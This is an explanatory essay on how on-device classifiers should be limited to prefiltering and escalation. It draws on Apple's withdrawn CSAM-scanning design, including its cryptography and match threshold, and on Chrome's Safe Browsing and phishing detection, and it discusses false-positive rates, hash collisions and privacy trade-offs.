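# Limiting On-Device Classifiers to Prefiltering and Escalation

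## What an on-device classifier can be allowed to do

An on-device classifier is a model or matching program that runs on the user's own phone, laptop or payment terminal and labels or scores an input, such as a photo, text message, card payment or spoken word. Such programs are common. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, counted 320 model files on one test installation of Apple's iOS 26.1, including models that sort text messages, categorise mail and analyse photos. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of mobile AI security, give the usual reasons for putting a model on the device: private data stays with its owner, the answer comes without a round trip to a server, and the feature works without a network.

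The same properties make the device an attractive place to judge what people store, send and do. A small model could in principle refuse a payment, lock an account or report the device's owner to the police within a fraction of a second. Under a cautious design principle, it should never do any of these alone. The device may filter, count or score, but a server or a person makes any decision that can seriously harm someone.

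### From an input to a flag

An image classifier first shrinks the picture to a fixed grid of numbers, then passes the grid through layers of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training. The result is a score for each category, usually between 0 and 1. The surrounding software flags the image if a score is above a set value, called the score threshold. Google's SafetyCore, an Android service that detects nudity, works this way. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) found in *Breaking SafetyCore* that explicit images push some of its scores above about 0.5, while harmless images do not.

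The manufacturer chooses the threshold that decides every borderline case. Apple's filter for text messages in US English uses 0.85 for the category "promotional", according to Agyemang and colleagues. A message that scores 0.84 therefore counts as an ordinary transactional one, and the filter has no rule-based check to catch what the model misses. A score of 0.85 does not mean an 85% chance of being right unless someone has checked the scores against outcomes (calibration).

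A matching program, by contrast, reduces each photo to a short fingerprint, called a perceptual hash, which survives cropping or recompression, and looks it up in a catalogue of known material. It can find only what is in that catalogue. Apple announced a plan in August 2021 to detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM) this way. *Overview of Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, a post on the blog Educated Guesswork, explains that the system would have missed any image not in the catalogue.

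The base rate is the share of all inputs that are what the classifier looks for. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags, and precision is the share of flagged inputs that deserve the flag. Suppose a phone holds 10,000 photos and the classifier is looking for 10 of them, a base rate of 0.1%. It flags 9 of the 10, but its false positive rate is 1%, so it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless photos. Only 9 of the 109 flags are right, a precision of about 8%, even though the classifier labels 99% of all the photos correctly. A stricter score threshold might cut the false positive rate to 0.1% and raise precision to about 41%, but the classifier would then catch only 7 of the 10.

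A match threshold is the number of separate flagged items an account must reach before anyone is notified. Apple set it at 30 in its plan for client-side scanning, which means checking content on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption, for material to block or report. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* explains that Apple chose 30 by assuming one error per million images and aiming for one wrongly flagged account in a trillion. The classifier in the example above would give an innocent owner about 100 false flags, well past 30, so a match threshold protects people only where errors on single items are already very rare.

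### The ladder of authority

A flag by itself changes nothing. Its effect depends on what the software does next, and the possibilities form a ladder.

At the lowest level, the device silently keeps a score or count that nobody reads. Apple's photo scan was close to this level while an account stayed below 30 matches, because the phone attached an encrypted voucher to each upload and Apple could not open the contents. At the next level, the device warns its owner. When SafetyCore flags an incoming picture, Google Messages blurs it and displays a warning. Apple announced a similar feature for children's accounts alongside the photo scan. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021) explains that the child could tap through the warning to see the picture, and that neither the message nor the image left the phone.

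The next step up from a warning is a hold, which keeps a message unsent or a payment pending until something releases it. *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (Broyde and Joshi, 2026) describes a screen for medical chatbots that holds suspicious text until a larger cloud model checks it. In the paper's tests, this check took roughly 0.6 to 1.6 seconds. A device without a network may wait much longer, so the designer has to choose in advance whether to allow the action (fail-open) or block it (fail-closed).

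Escalation, the fourth rung, passes the case to a server or a person with the authority to decide it. Broyde and Joshi escalate on suspicion. The input passes if the small model's estimated probability of a violation is below a threshold, and otherwise the cloud model decides. (Their small model runs on an application server, but the logic is the same on a phone.) *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* (2025) describes a common alternative, escalating on doubt, in which the device defers to the cloud when the probability of its most likely answer falls below a set level. The suspicion rule sends every flag to the stronger model, while the doubt rule lets the device decide every case in which its confidence is high, including flags.

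The most permissive arrangement lets the device act alone. Broyde and Joshi describe a variant of their design that does this for part of the traffic. The small model uses two thresholds, clearing whatever scores below the lower one, blocking whatever scores at or above the upper one, and escalating the rest. Acting alone isn't necessarily alarming, since a spam filter does it whenever it moves an advertisement to the spam folder.

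Even a prefilter, a first check that takes little compute and only selects inputs for closer examination, makes the final decision on whatever it clears. *A Cascaded Edge-Cloud Architecture for Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) describes a local model that examines photographs of the retina and forwards 49.52% of them to a cloud model. The rest get no second check, and on the test images the local model missed 3 cases that called for referral. In medical screening, such a miss harms the person being screened, whereas in a scheme that reports people to the police, wrongly clearing a photo doesn't harm its owner but may leave a victim unprotected.

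### What makes a decision consequential

A consequential decision is an action that can seriously harm someone and is hard to undo, such as a police report, an account closure or a refused payment. If a classifier blurs a holiday photo, the owner can reveal it with one tap. But an action can do serious harm and still be reversed later. A card refused at a petrol station at night may strand the driver, even if the bank restores the card in the morning. Under Apple's plan, if the company closed someone's account by mistake, that person could appeal and get it back, but by then Apple would already have sent the report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases.

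The harm a classifier can do also depends on who learns of its flags. An owner who gets a needless warning can overrule it, but a flag can do more harm if the phone also reports it to someone else, even when the model and threshold are the same. In Apple's feature for children's accounts, the phone of a child under 13 would also have notified the adult in charge of the family plan if the child went ahead despite the warning. New America pointed out that an abusive spouse could register a partner's phone as a child's and learn something about the partner's messages.

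Legislators and regulators draw the line elsewhere. In their 2017 draft guidance on automated decisions, EU regulators based it on the effect on the person. As the law firm Allen & Overy summarised it, the effect must be more than trivial and able to significantly influence someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, and the refusal of credit for a significant purchase would qualify. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines its scope by subject. It covers decisions on education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services, and it excludes content moderation and fraud prevention. An account closure over a flagged photo, or a payment refused on suspicion of fraud, could therefore do serious harm and still fall outside the statute.

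On another point, the Colorado text is stricter than the ladder suggests, because a system can "materially influence" a decision merely by scoring or classifying. A device that only escalates is therefore not automatically exempt. The act defines meaningful human review as review by a trained person who has the power to override the decision, considers the primary evidence, and does not default to the system's output. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending court challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

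### Why limit the device's authority

One reason to limit on-device classifiers is their small size. Developers typically train a model on larger machines and then compress it to fit the device's memory, processor and battery, as *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) explains. *Confidence-Gated Cloud-Edge Cascade Triage via Variational Risk Minimization for Medical Imaging* (2026) gives an idea of how much less accurate a small model can be. It measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random true case above a random harmless one. The small model reached an AUC of 0.842 in 14 milliseconds, while the cloud model reached 0.962 in 450 milliseconds.

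The gap between small and large models varies. After training on the specific task, Broyde and Joshi's small model classified 98.90% of test texts correctly, against 99.20% for a cloud model, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the test used 1,000 synthetic texts and covered four written rules. Without such training, the same model scored 88.44% on a set of medical-safety prompts and 80.09% on a harder set from which Broyde and Joshi had removed telltale words. A small model can evidently match a large one on a narrow, well-specified task, but decisions about police reports and account closures seldom depend on questions of that kind.

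The distinctions a classifier has to make tend to depend on context, and the device usually has little of it. New America observed that nobody had built a filter that reliably reports pornography without also reporting medical images, fine art and people in bathing suits, and argued that such distinctions typically need a person. Agyemang and colleagues found a related weakness in Apple's message filters, which labelled 8 or 9 of 10 hand-written phishing messages as transactional. Ten messages are a tiny sample, and the filters are meant to separate advertising from other mail, but the result does show that a label means little when a model is used for a purpose it wasn't built for.

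Models on devices also become outdated. Those built into Apple's operating system change only when the system does. Four of the six message-filter files that Agyemang and colleagues took from an iPhone X running iOS 16.7 were byte-for-byte identical to files still shipping with iOS 26.1. Other models depend on separate downloads, and the Brazilian Portuguese message filter at first failed to load on the test device because one of its components had not yet arrived. A server operator can correct a faulty model for everyone with one update, but a faulty model on a phone stays in use until that phone gets an update.

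The security reason is different because it concerns errors that people deliberately look for. Whoever owns the device can copy the model. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), a survey of 46,753 Android apps, found that 41% of those with on-device models left them unprotected, and that even encrypted models could easily be recovered. More recently, Agyemang and colleagues could read the weights in 368 of the 1,137 Apple model files they collected. An attacker with a copy can test inputs without a server operator noticing the failed attempts, then use only those that work. Guyomard and colleagues did this with SafetyCore and produced both false positives and false negatives. Since many phones carry the same model, an input that fools one will often fool the rest. In a review of 71 papers, Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that about a third of the work on attacks dealt with fooling the model, but no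 defence paper addressed the problem.

A matching program has the same weakness if its list of images leaks. Educated Guesswork explains that Apple meant to keep the list unreadable because people who knew its contents could avoid or alter the listed images, or could get someone investigated by sending them an innocuous picture that matched.

Huang and colleagues caution against overestimating what an attacker gains by stealing a model. A copy does not let the attacker control the input to the model on someone else's phone, which the phone's owner normally controls. This is reassuring for an app that checks its owner's skin for cancer, but much less so for a classifier used to judge people. An owner who wants to evade a scan of his own photos controls the input, and a stranger who sends a message chooses every character in it.

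Since secrecy is hard to keep, limiting what a flag can trigger is a more dependable protection. The more a flag can trigger, the more useful a stolen model generally is to an attacker. A planted false alarm wastes a moment of the victim's time if the flag only blurs a picture, but it can bring an innocent person under investigation if the flag sends a report to the police. Software engineers have a similar long-standing rule. MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers servers that rely on a check performed on the user's side. It advises repeating every such check on the server, and notes that the damage depends on what the check was protecting. It adds that the check on the device is still useful, because an input that reaches the server when the device should have rejected it may be a sign of an attack.

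This limit on how useful a stolen model is to an attacker holds better for false alarms than for misses. A reviewer can reject a planted match but never sees a photo that slipped past the prefilter, and the server cannot repeat the check if encryption hides the content from it. A second check must also differ from the first. Apple's message filter has two tiers, but Agyemang and colleagues do not consider the second independent because both process the same text in the same way.

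### Five views on how far to go

Under one view, the device counts matches against a catalogue, and people get involved only after an account reaches the match threshold. Under another, the device screens cases and a stronger model on a server decides each one it flags. A third lets the device settle small cases by itself, within limits that a central authority sets. Some would go further and let it act alone wherever waiting for an answer would cause harm. Others want it to warn its owner and report to no one.

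They disagree about how many innocent people a classifier would flag at a given error rate, whether a small model's score is reliable enough to set the escalation threshold, and whether reviewers catch the device's mistakes. They also disagree about whether EU law should require human review before a report, and what the device should do when the classifier's result is uncertain or the device is offline.

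## Count matches on the device, then let people decide

A single match is weak evidence against anyone, because the program may have confused two pictures or somebody may have built a harmless picture to fool it. On the most cautious view, one match should have no effect: the owner gets no warning, the company opens no file, and nobody looks at the photo. People decide what to do only after matches accumulate on one account.

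The argument works best for offences where people keep collections. Someone who collects abuse images may well have dozens that are already catalogued, while an innocent person with a large photo library might have one false match and more likely has none. Counting matches therefore separates the two far better than a single comparison. Forsyth (2021) made this case in *Apple's CSAM detection technology*, after Apple had shown him its test results. He expected the matching to miss a moderate share of known images, but thought it nearly certain to catch anyone who tried to store many of them.

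Apple worked out a full design of this kind for iCloud Photos, its online photo storage, but withdrew it before launch after strong criticism over privacy and security. It built the cryptography so that the phone could not detect single matches and Apple's servers could not read them, rather than merely promising to ignore them.

### From a photo to a voucher

Before a phone uploads a photo, it computes the photo's perceptual hash with NeuralHash, a program that reduces the picture to 96 bits. In Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), a colour photo and its black-and-white copy have the same hash. NeuralHash is a neural network, but Apple did not train it to recognise abuse.

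The phone then compares the hash with a catalogue that it cannot read. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes the method, a form of private set intersection, which finds the items two parties have in common without exposing the rest. Apple picks a secret number α and turns each catalogued hash y into a point H(y) on an elliptic curve. A computer can easily add points on the curve or multiply one by a whole number, but no practical way is known to recover the multiplier from the product. Every phone receives a table that holds α·H(y) at a position that depends on y. Random points fill the empty positions, and without α a phone cannot tell them from real entries.

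For its own photo, the phone looks up the entry P at the matching position. It picks two random numbers, β and γ, and computes

Q = β·H(y) + γ·G and S = β·P + γ·L,

where G is a fixed public point and L = α·G, which Apple sends out with the table. The phone derives a key from S, uses it to lock a small data packet called a safety voucher, and uploads the voucher and Q along with the photo. It keeps S to itself.

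Apple's server multiplies Q by α. If the photo is in the catalogue, P equals α·H(y), so α·Q equals S and the server can open the voucher. Otherwise, α·Q is unrelated to S and the server can't open it. (The full protocol repeats this for two table positions per photo.) The phone runs the same steps either way and never receives the result. This is deliberate, because someone could otherwise use a phone to test one picture after another and map the catalogue. It also means that the phone can't act on a match or detect that its owner has reached the threshold.

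Opening a voucher this way removes only its outer layer. The photo's hash and a "visual derivative", such as a low-resolution copy, are still locked inside with a second key. The phone creates this key for the whole account and never sends it to Apple in one piece.

### A key in pieces

Threshold secret sharing splits a key into shares so that a fixed number of them recovers the key and any smaller number reveals nothing about it. For example, if the secret is 7 and two shares should recover it, we can choose a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x. The shares are other points on the line, such as (2, 13) and (5, 22), and we can make as many as we like. Someone who has only (2, 13) learns nothing about the secret, because a line through that point can cross the axis at any height. Someone who also has (5, 22) can find the secret, because only one line passes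 through both points. Its slope is (22 − 13) / (5 − 2) = 3, so it crosses the axis at 13 − 2 × 3 = 7.

A higher threshold needs a curve of higher degree. Three points fix a parabola, and 30 points fix a polynomial of degree 29. Real systems do the arithmetic in a finite field, a closed set of numbers in which every possible secret stays equally likely until the last necessary share arrives. Pinkas (2021), in *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System*, notes that this part of the design is safe even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The blinded catalogue and the outer layer lack that guarantee because they depend on standard encryption methods, which nobody is known to be able to break with present technology.

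In Apple's design the secret is the account key, and the voucher for each photo carries a different share of it under the outer layer. Apple can extract a share only from a photo that matches. Having 29 shares is no use, but with 30 Apple can rebuild the key and open every matching voucher from that account, including those that arrived months earlier. (Apple says an account must exceed the threshold, so the number may strictly be 31.) Vouchers for photos that do not match stay locked, because their outer layer never opens.

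All of an owner's devices use the same account key, so a photo that appears on both a phone and a tablet counts once. But if the owner copies the same picture separately onto each device, it counts twice. Bhowmick and colleagues acknowledge the problem but leave it to an unspecified mechanism outside the protocol. Without such a mechanism, each separate copy of a wrongly matched picture would move an innocent owner closer to the threshold, even though there was only one error.

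### Hiding the count

Apple can still count matches that secret sharing keeps it from reading, because the server can detect which vouchers have opened. The phone therefore replaces some real vouchers with synthetic ones. A synthetic voucher always opens at the outer layer, but it contains a random point instead of a share and zeros instead of picture data.

In an example from Decentralized Thoughts' *The private set intersection (PSI) protocol of the Apple CSAM detection system* (2021), the server finds 95 vouchers that open, of which 25 are real matches and 70 are synthetic. With a threshold of 30, it cannot rebuild the key or identify the real matches. Once enough real shares have arrived, a decoding algorithm can identify the points that lie on a common curve and discard the random ones, as long as the number of synthetic vouchers stays within a limit fixed in advance.

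Synthetic vouchers hide the number of real matches less well than the encryption protects the photos. As Educated Guesswork points out, an account cannot have more real matches than vouchers that open, and a server that knows the rate of synthetic vouchers can estimate how many are real. Suppose a phone makes 1% of its vouchers synthetic and has uploaded 7,000 photos. Apple would expect about 70 synthetic vouchers, so if 95 vouchers opened, that would suggest roughly 25 real matches. The estimate would be less precise if the rate varied from phone to phone. In *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI (ftPSI-AD)*, Open Privacy objected that Apple never quantified the uncertainty it was aiming for.

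Parsons (2021) notes in *The Problems and Complications of Apple Monitoring for Child Sexual Abuse Material* that Apple held the keys to the photos stored in iCloud. Each voucher carries an identifier for its photo, so Apple could also, in principle, have opened the pictures behind those 95 vouchers directly, without waiting for a thirtieth match. Only its own policy prevented this. The threshold would have been a real barrier if the photos had been end-to-end encrypted, because Apple would not have had the keys. Educated Guesswork suggested at the time that Apple might be preparing to introduce such encryption.

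### Why 30

According to Parsons, Apple at first kept the threshold secret so that people could not game it. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported that Apple disclosed the number about a week after the announcement.

Apple (2021) justified the threshold of 30 matches in a security review. It had compared 100 million harmless photos with hashes from the collection of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and found 3 false matches. It found none in a separate test on about 500,000 images of adult pornography. To meet its target of one wrongly flagged account in a trillion, Apple assumed a more cautious rate of one false match per million photos and a library larger than any in iCloud. Thirty false matches in one library are that unlikely only if each is independent of the others.

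Apple promised to keep the threshold high enough to meet the one-in-a-trillion error standard, but said it might change the number from 30 after seeing how NeuralHash performed on real photos. It also promised to publish the threshold for each version of its operating system and to let users look it up on their own devices.

One in a million is about 33 times the measured rate, so the safety margin is smaller than the two orders of magnitude, or factor of 100, that Apple described. The test on pornography, the kind of legal picture one might most expect to resemble the catalogue, is also weaker evidence than it seems. Even if the true rate were 6 false matches per million, a test of 500,000 images would produce none about one time in 20.

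A more serious doubt is whether the errors are independent. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel took NeuralHash from an iPhone and ran it on 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces. They found 12 cases in which clearly different pictures had the same hash, and none in an equally large set of pictures without people. Apple reproduced their results. The test compared the photos with one another and not with a catalogue of abuse images, so its rates are not directly comparable with Apple's one in a million. But if false matches concentrate on faces, they may also concentrate on certain people's libraries, since many owners keep hundreds of photos of the same few faces. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel accept that a threshold and later review can greatly reduce the number of people wrongly flagged.

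### After the threshold

A count does not protect against someone who makes false matches on purpose, because an attacker who can make one falsely matching picture can make 30. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* describes how, within two weeks of the announcement, a programmer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and Cory Cornelius then constructed two different pictures with the same hash. To frame someone, an attacker would also need the hash of a catalogued image, which anyone who has such an image can compute. The victim would then have to keep the doctored pictures and upload them.

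MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reports that Apple told journalists the extracted program was a generic version, not the final one. Apple also said that once an account passed the threshold, its servers would run a different perceptual hash on the low-resolution copies and compare the results with the known material. Only cases that matched again would go to a person.

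According to Educated Guesswork, this second hash protects against forged pictures only if it is independent and secret. It must be independent so that it is unlikely to confuse the same pictures as NeuralHash, and secret because an attacker who had it could design a picture to fool both. Secrecy is easier to maintain here than on a phone because the program runs only on servers, and Apple could replace a compromised version without changing anyone's device. Independence is harder for outsiders to judge. Educated Guesswork suspected that the two hashes had a similar structure and asked Apple to publish figures on how often they make the same mistake.

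In the last check, a person looks at the low-resolution copies. Reviewers can catch false matches produced by chance or by an attacker, because they can see what a photo shows regardless of its hash. They can also catch mistakes in the catalogue. Apple never receives the original abuse images, so its reviewers decide only whether a flagged photo shows child sexual abuse, without comparing it with a catalogued one. If a government had slipped a protest poster into the catalogue, reviewers would see 30 pictures of posters and, under Apple's rules, pass the case to its engineers instead of filing a report.

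If the reviewers confirm that the images are abuse material, they close the account and report its owner to NCMEC, which works with the police. Reviewers can report only accounts that have passed the threshold, and they do not control the software that counts matches, so a malicious reviewer cannot pick a target. Faulty software cannot report anyone on its own because a reviewer must first confirm the images.

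None of these checks would protect a person if someone else planted genuine abuse images on their phone. Parsons warns that governments which already use malware against journalists and dissidents could use it to place known images on their devices. The images would pass the threshold because they are in the catalogue, the second hash would confirm them, and a careful reviewer would recognise what they show.

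### What the design gives up

Apple's reviewers can't tell an offender with 29 matches from someone with none, so nobody examines the account, however serious the images are. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly of Apple's Curate's Egg* (2021), from the SafeToNet Foundation, a child-protection charity, described the plan as primarily a privacy announcement rather than a safeguarding one. Drafts of EU law have since proposed a much lower threshold, a "two hits" rule.

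An offender could actually store more than 29 images, because the matching misses some. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that NeuralHash gave different hashes to 64.7% of the near-identical face photos that it should have matched. At that rate, an offender could store about 85 catalogued images before the expected number of matches reached 30. Their test was strict, since it accepted only exact matches and included photos with a changed filter or a slightly different pose. But even untouched copies can fail to match. Ygvar noticed that different Apple devices produce slightly different hashes for the same picture, because small rounding errors build up across more than 200 layers of the network.

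The protocol itself causes a few more misses. Apple drops some catalogue entries because they do not fit into the table on the phone, although it draws a new random selection with each update. A synthetic voucher may also replace a real match by chance. Educated Guesswork estimates that this would raise the effective threshold by a match or two at most.

Reports also come late. In Bhowmick and colleagues' design, the server checks whether the threshold has been reached at intervals, "say, once a week", but most of the delay comes from waiting for matches to accumulate. Someone who saved one known image a month would take two and a half years to reach 30 matches. The delay may matter little for old images in a private collection, but it could matter a great deal if the same person is abusing a child now. Apple cannot use the count to put that case first.

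The process depends on photos being uploaded. A phone with iCloud Photos switched off computes no hashes and sends no vouchers, so anyone can avoid the check by changing that setting. Apple planned to start with accounts registered in the United States, and Parsons expected some offenders to register elsewhere. The process also depends on the phone following the protocol. An owner who gained control of the phone's software could make it send worthless vouchers, or so many synthetic ones that the decoding algorithm failed, although Bhowmick and colleagues note that the server could detect an excess.

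Innocent users must trust a catalogue they cannot inspect. Apple proposed to include only hashes submitted by at least two child-safety organisations in countries under different governments. It would publish a fingerprint of the catalogue for users to compare with the one on their phones, and outside auditors could check how Apple had built it. Educated Guesswork found these measures less reassuring than they sound. Two governments could agree to submit each other's unwanted images, and an audit would show only that two organisations had supplied the same hash, not what the picture contained. Users checking the fingerprint would also have to trust their phones to display the correct one.

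The reviewers are meant to stop such images from leading to a report, so users must trust them and Apple's instructions to them as well. Apple said it would refuse any request to add other material to the catalogue or to have reviewers report it. Parsons doubted that the company could keep this promise, or resist pressure to lower the threshold, in a country where the law demanded otherwise. He pointed out that Apple had already stored Chinese users' iCloud data on servers that state authorities could access and had altered parts of its operating system at Russia's request.

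## Screen on the device, then let a server decide

Apple's design waited for about 30 matches because a single match is weak evidence. Waiting would be too slow for phishing pages, which imitate a bank or another trusted site to steal passwords. Such a page has to fool a visitor only once, and it may be too new to be in any catalogue. Google's Chrome browser therefore checks each page quickly on the device, and a stronger system on a server evaluates every suspicious one straight away.

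The same arrangement could screen payments or messages. If the device's risk score is low, the check ends and nothing leaves the device. If the score is middling or high, even 0.99, the device only requests a verdict from the server, sending it selected data such as a web address, some measurements of the page or the page's text. The server combines these with what its operator already knows and returns a verdict. Only that verdict can set off a warning, a hold or a report.

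Hoang Nguyen Dai (2025), in *How visual model in client-side detection works?*, asked Chrome's developers whether the browser's two phishing models could trigger a warning. Daniel Rubery, a Chrome engineer, replied that neither could do so alone. Google designs the on-device models to use few resources and to have high recall, which means they catch a large share of phishing pages. But it wants its warnings to have high precision, which means few of them are false alarms, so it relies on a server that has more information than the browser.

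Like Apple's second hash, a model that runs only on servers is also easier to update and keep secret. Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, spent three years analyzing Chrome's phishing detection, whose source code is largely public. They reconstructed the models, features and thresholds on the device, but could only guess what Google's servers did with the results.

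### Checking an address

Google Safe Browsing, which supplies lists of dangerous sites to Chrome, Firefox, Safari and other browsers, can do its first check without a model. Google's *Local List Mode* describes the procedure. When someone opens example.com/login/bank, the browser breaks the address into expressions such as "example.com/login/bank", "example.com/login/" and "example.com/", so that a listing can cover one page or a whole site. It hashes each expression to 256 bits and looks up the first 4 bytes of the hash in a list stored on the device.

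If none of these short prefixes is on the list, the browser treats the page as safe without contacting Google. If one is, the browser sends that prefix to Google, which returns the full hash of every dangerous address whose hash begins with it. The browser warns the user only if one of these hashes matches in full. It stores the answer for a while, so a second visit may not need another request.

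A 4-byte prefix can take about 4.3 billion values. If the list held 4.3 million entries, about 1 in 1,000 harmless expressions would match one by accident, and comparing full hashes would then rule out the match. So short prefixes cause some needless requests but practically no false warnings. They also save space, since a list of that size would take up about 17 megabytes instead of the 138 needed for full hashes. According to a design document from Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is built, the common case needs only a lookup in the browser's memory.

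A list on the device is always somewhat out of date. Google's *Real Time Mode* addresses this weakness by reversing the prefilter. The device also keeps a list of sites that are probably harmless. If an address is on that list, the browser does only the local check described above. For any other address, it sends the hash prefixes to the server, even if nothing about the address looks suspicious.

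According to SC Magazine's *more robust google chrome safe browsing protections introduced*, Google expected real-time checks to stop 25% more phishing attempts. Google can add a site to the server's list as soon as it discovers the site, and that list can grow larger than a phone could hold. But if nobody has examined a page yet, its hash isn't on any list, and the browser receives no warning.

### Scoring the page

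To catch phishing pages that are on no list, Chrome has to examine the pages themselves. Pourmohamad and colleagues describe two models that do this on the device. One scores the page's address, words and structure, and the other compares its appearance with that of sites phishers often imitate. Chrome downloads both models and their thresholds, so Google can adjust them without releasing a new version of the browser. Over the three years, the content model's threshold moved from 0.5 to about 0.9, then to 0.2, and back to 0.5, as Google changed the model.

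If either model's score passes its threshold, Chrome sends the address and 21 features of the page to Safe Browsing. Pourmohamad and colleagues wrote that the browser also shows a warning at this point, but according to Rubery, who works on the system, Chrome warns only if Safe Browsing confirms that the page is phishing.

Chromium's *How Safe Browsing Lookup Interacts with Navigation* explains that an address check holds up the page, so the visitor sees nothing until it is complete. Google has since announced a way to let pages load during a real-time check. The phishing models run after the page has started to appear, so they cause no wait, but a quick visitor could begin typing a password before the warning arrives. Speed therefore matters for safety as well as comfort. Chromium Blog's *Faster and more efficient phishing detection in M92* (2021) reports that Google made the phishing check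 50 times faster.

*Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) describes how Google added a language model, Gemini Nano, to the device in May 2025. Tech support scams try to convince people that their computer has a serious fault, often by filling the screen and disabling the keyboard. If a page used a feature typical of these scams, such as keyboard locking, Chrome gave the page's contents to Gemini Nano, which extracted signals such as the page's intent. Chrome sent these signals to Safe Browsing, which combined them with other information about the site and decided whether to warn the user.

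The system then had three stages: a simple trigger, a small language model and a server. Bawa and colleagues gave two reasons for putting the language model on the device. The average malicious site exists for less than 10 minutes, so Google's crawlers, the programs that visit pages automatically, often arrive too late. Many scam sites also show crawlers a harmless page, a trick called cloaking, while the user's browser loads the real one.

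### The 2026 change

In October 2026 Google announced that it had moved the language model to its servers. In the announcement, reposted as *Google Chrome latest defenses against evolving web scams*, Google said the on-device version had worked well against tech support scams. Google moved to a more powerful model to cover other scams, such as fake antivirus warnings and fake browser updates, and to reach everyone who had turned on Enhanced Protection, Chrome's optional stricter mode. The earlier version had run only on supported devices. Chrome's on-device model takes up 4.27 gigabytes and installs only on qualifying desktop computers, according to TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*.

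The server's model now assesses which brand a page represents, what the page is for and how likely it is to be a scam. Safe Browsing weighs these assessments with the domain's reputation and other signals before reaching a verdict. Chrome still supplies the page as the user sees it and when the user sees it, so the move keeps both advantages that Google had claimed for on-device detection. But users lose privacy, because the page's text now leaves their computers.

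Chrome also has two levels of warning, the familiar full-page red one for sites that Safe Browsing rates as dangerous with high confidence and a milder one for less certain cases. Gangwar (2026), in *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers*, notes that users who see the milder warning can leave or mark the site as safe. This warning lets Google act on weaker evidence, since a mistake does the visitor little harm.

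A mistake may harm the site's owner more, by driving away visitors and damaging the site's reputation. Rijo (2026), in *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*, points out that Google did not publish the thresholds, the expected number of extra warnings, or any way for an owner to have a mistaken verdict reviewed. Moving a decision from a device to a server makes it better informed but doesn't by itself give anyone a right to appeal it.

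Google's main figure for the benefit is hard to interpret. TechRadar's *Chrome has a new AI-powered ‘enhanced protection’ mode* reported Google's 2025 claim that Enhanced Protection kept users "twice as safe" as the standard mode, and in 2026 Google raised this to ten times. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes*, explains that the newer figure compares the average number of warnings that users of each mode see. False warnings would raise it just as much as correct ones. The figure shows that Chrome warns Enhanced Protection users far more often, but it doesn't measure how many of them lose money.

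### What screening saves

Google's announcements do not give the share of page loads that Chrome escalates. Bawa and colleagues said only that Chrome ran Gemini Nano "sparingly". The share can vary widely between systems. The retina screening described earlier forwarded almost half of its images.

Suppose that people load 10 million pages, that the device escalates 0.5% of them, and that each server check takes 100 milliseconds. The 50,000 escalated pages then cost 5,000 seconds of waiting in total, or about 83 minutes. If the device sent every page, the total would be 1 million seconds, or 11.6 days. The average falls from 100 milliseconds per page to half a millisecond, although anyone whose page is escalated still waits the full 100. (The device's own check takes time too, on all 10 million pages.)

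Screening also changes the errors. Suppose 1,000 of the pages are scams and the device escalates 800 of them. The server detects 95% of the scams it receives and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless pages.

| | Screen first | Send everything |
|---|---|---|
| Pages sent to the server | 50,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Total time spent on server checks | 83 minutes | 11.6 days |
| Scams caught | 760 | 950 |
| Harmless pages wrongly flagged | about 49 | about 10,000 |

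The figure of 49 is optimistic. The harmless pages that a device escalates are those that look most like scams, so the server would probably misjudge them more often than ordinary pages. But even if it did so ten times as often, it would wrongly flag about 490 pages instead of 10,000. Screening on the device would also miss 190 scams that the server would have caught if it had seen every page.

Some programs ask the server about every address. Google's *No Storage Real Time Mode* describes this option for software that cannot conveniently keep a list, and notes that it may use more network bandwidth. These programs still send only hash prefixes. Sending the full text of every page would use far more bandwidth and give the operator a record of every page its users read.

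### What escalation discloses

In the example, 49,200 of the 50,000 escalated pages are harmless, so most of the data that reaches the server comes from people who have not encountered a scam. How much this matters depends on what the device sends.

Checking a web address discloses the least. Many addresses share the same 4-byte prefix, so Google can't tell from one prefix which page somebody opened. Several prefixes from the same address narrow the possibilities much further. Google allows a browser to send them in separate requests or mix in random prefixes as decoys, up to 30 prefixes per request. For real-time checks in Chrome, Google also routes requests through a privacy server run by another company, Fastly, to hide the user's IP address from Safe Browsing.

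Chrome discloses more with the phishing models, because it sends the full address along with the features. Under the 2025 design, it also sent Gemini Nano's summary of the page to Google, but only for users who had chosen Enhanced Protection. Since the 2026 change, Chrome has sent the text itself. The text of a public scam page reveals little about the visitor beyond the visit, but a page behind a login might contain a bank balance or a doctor's letter, which a false alarm could send to Google.

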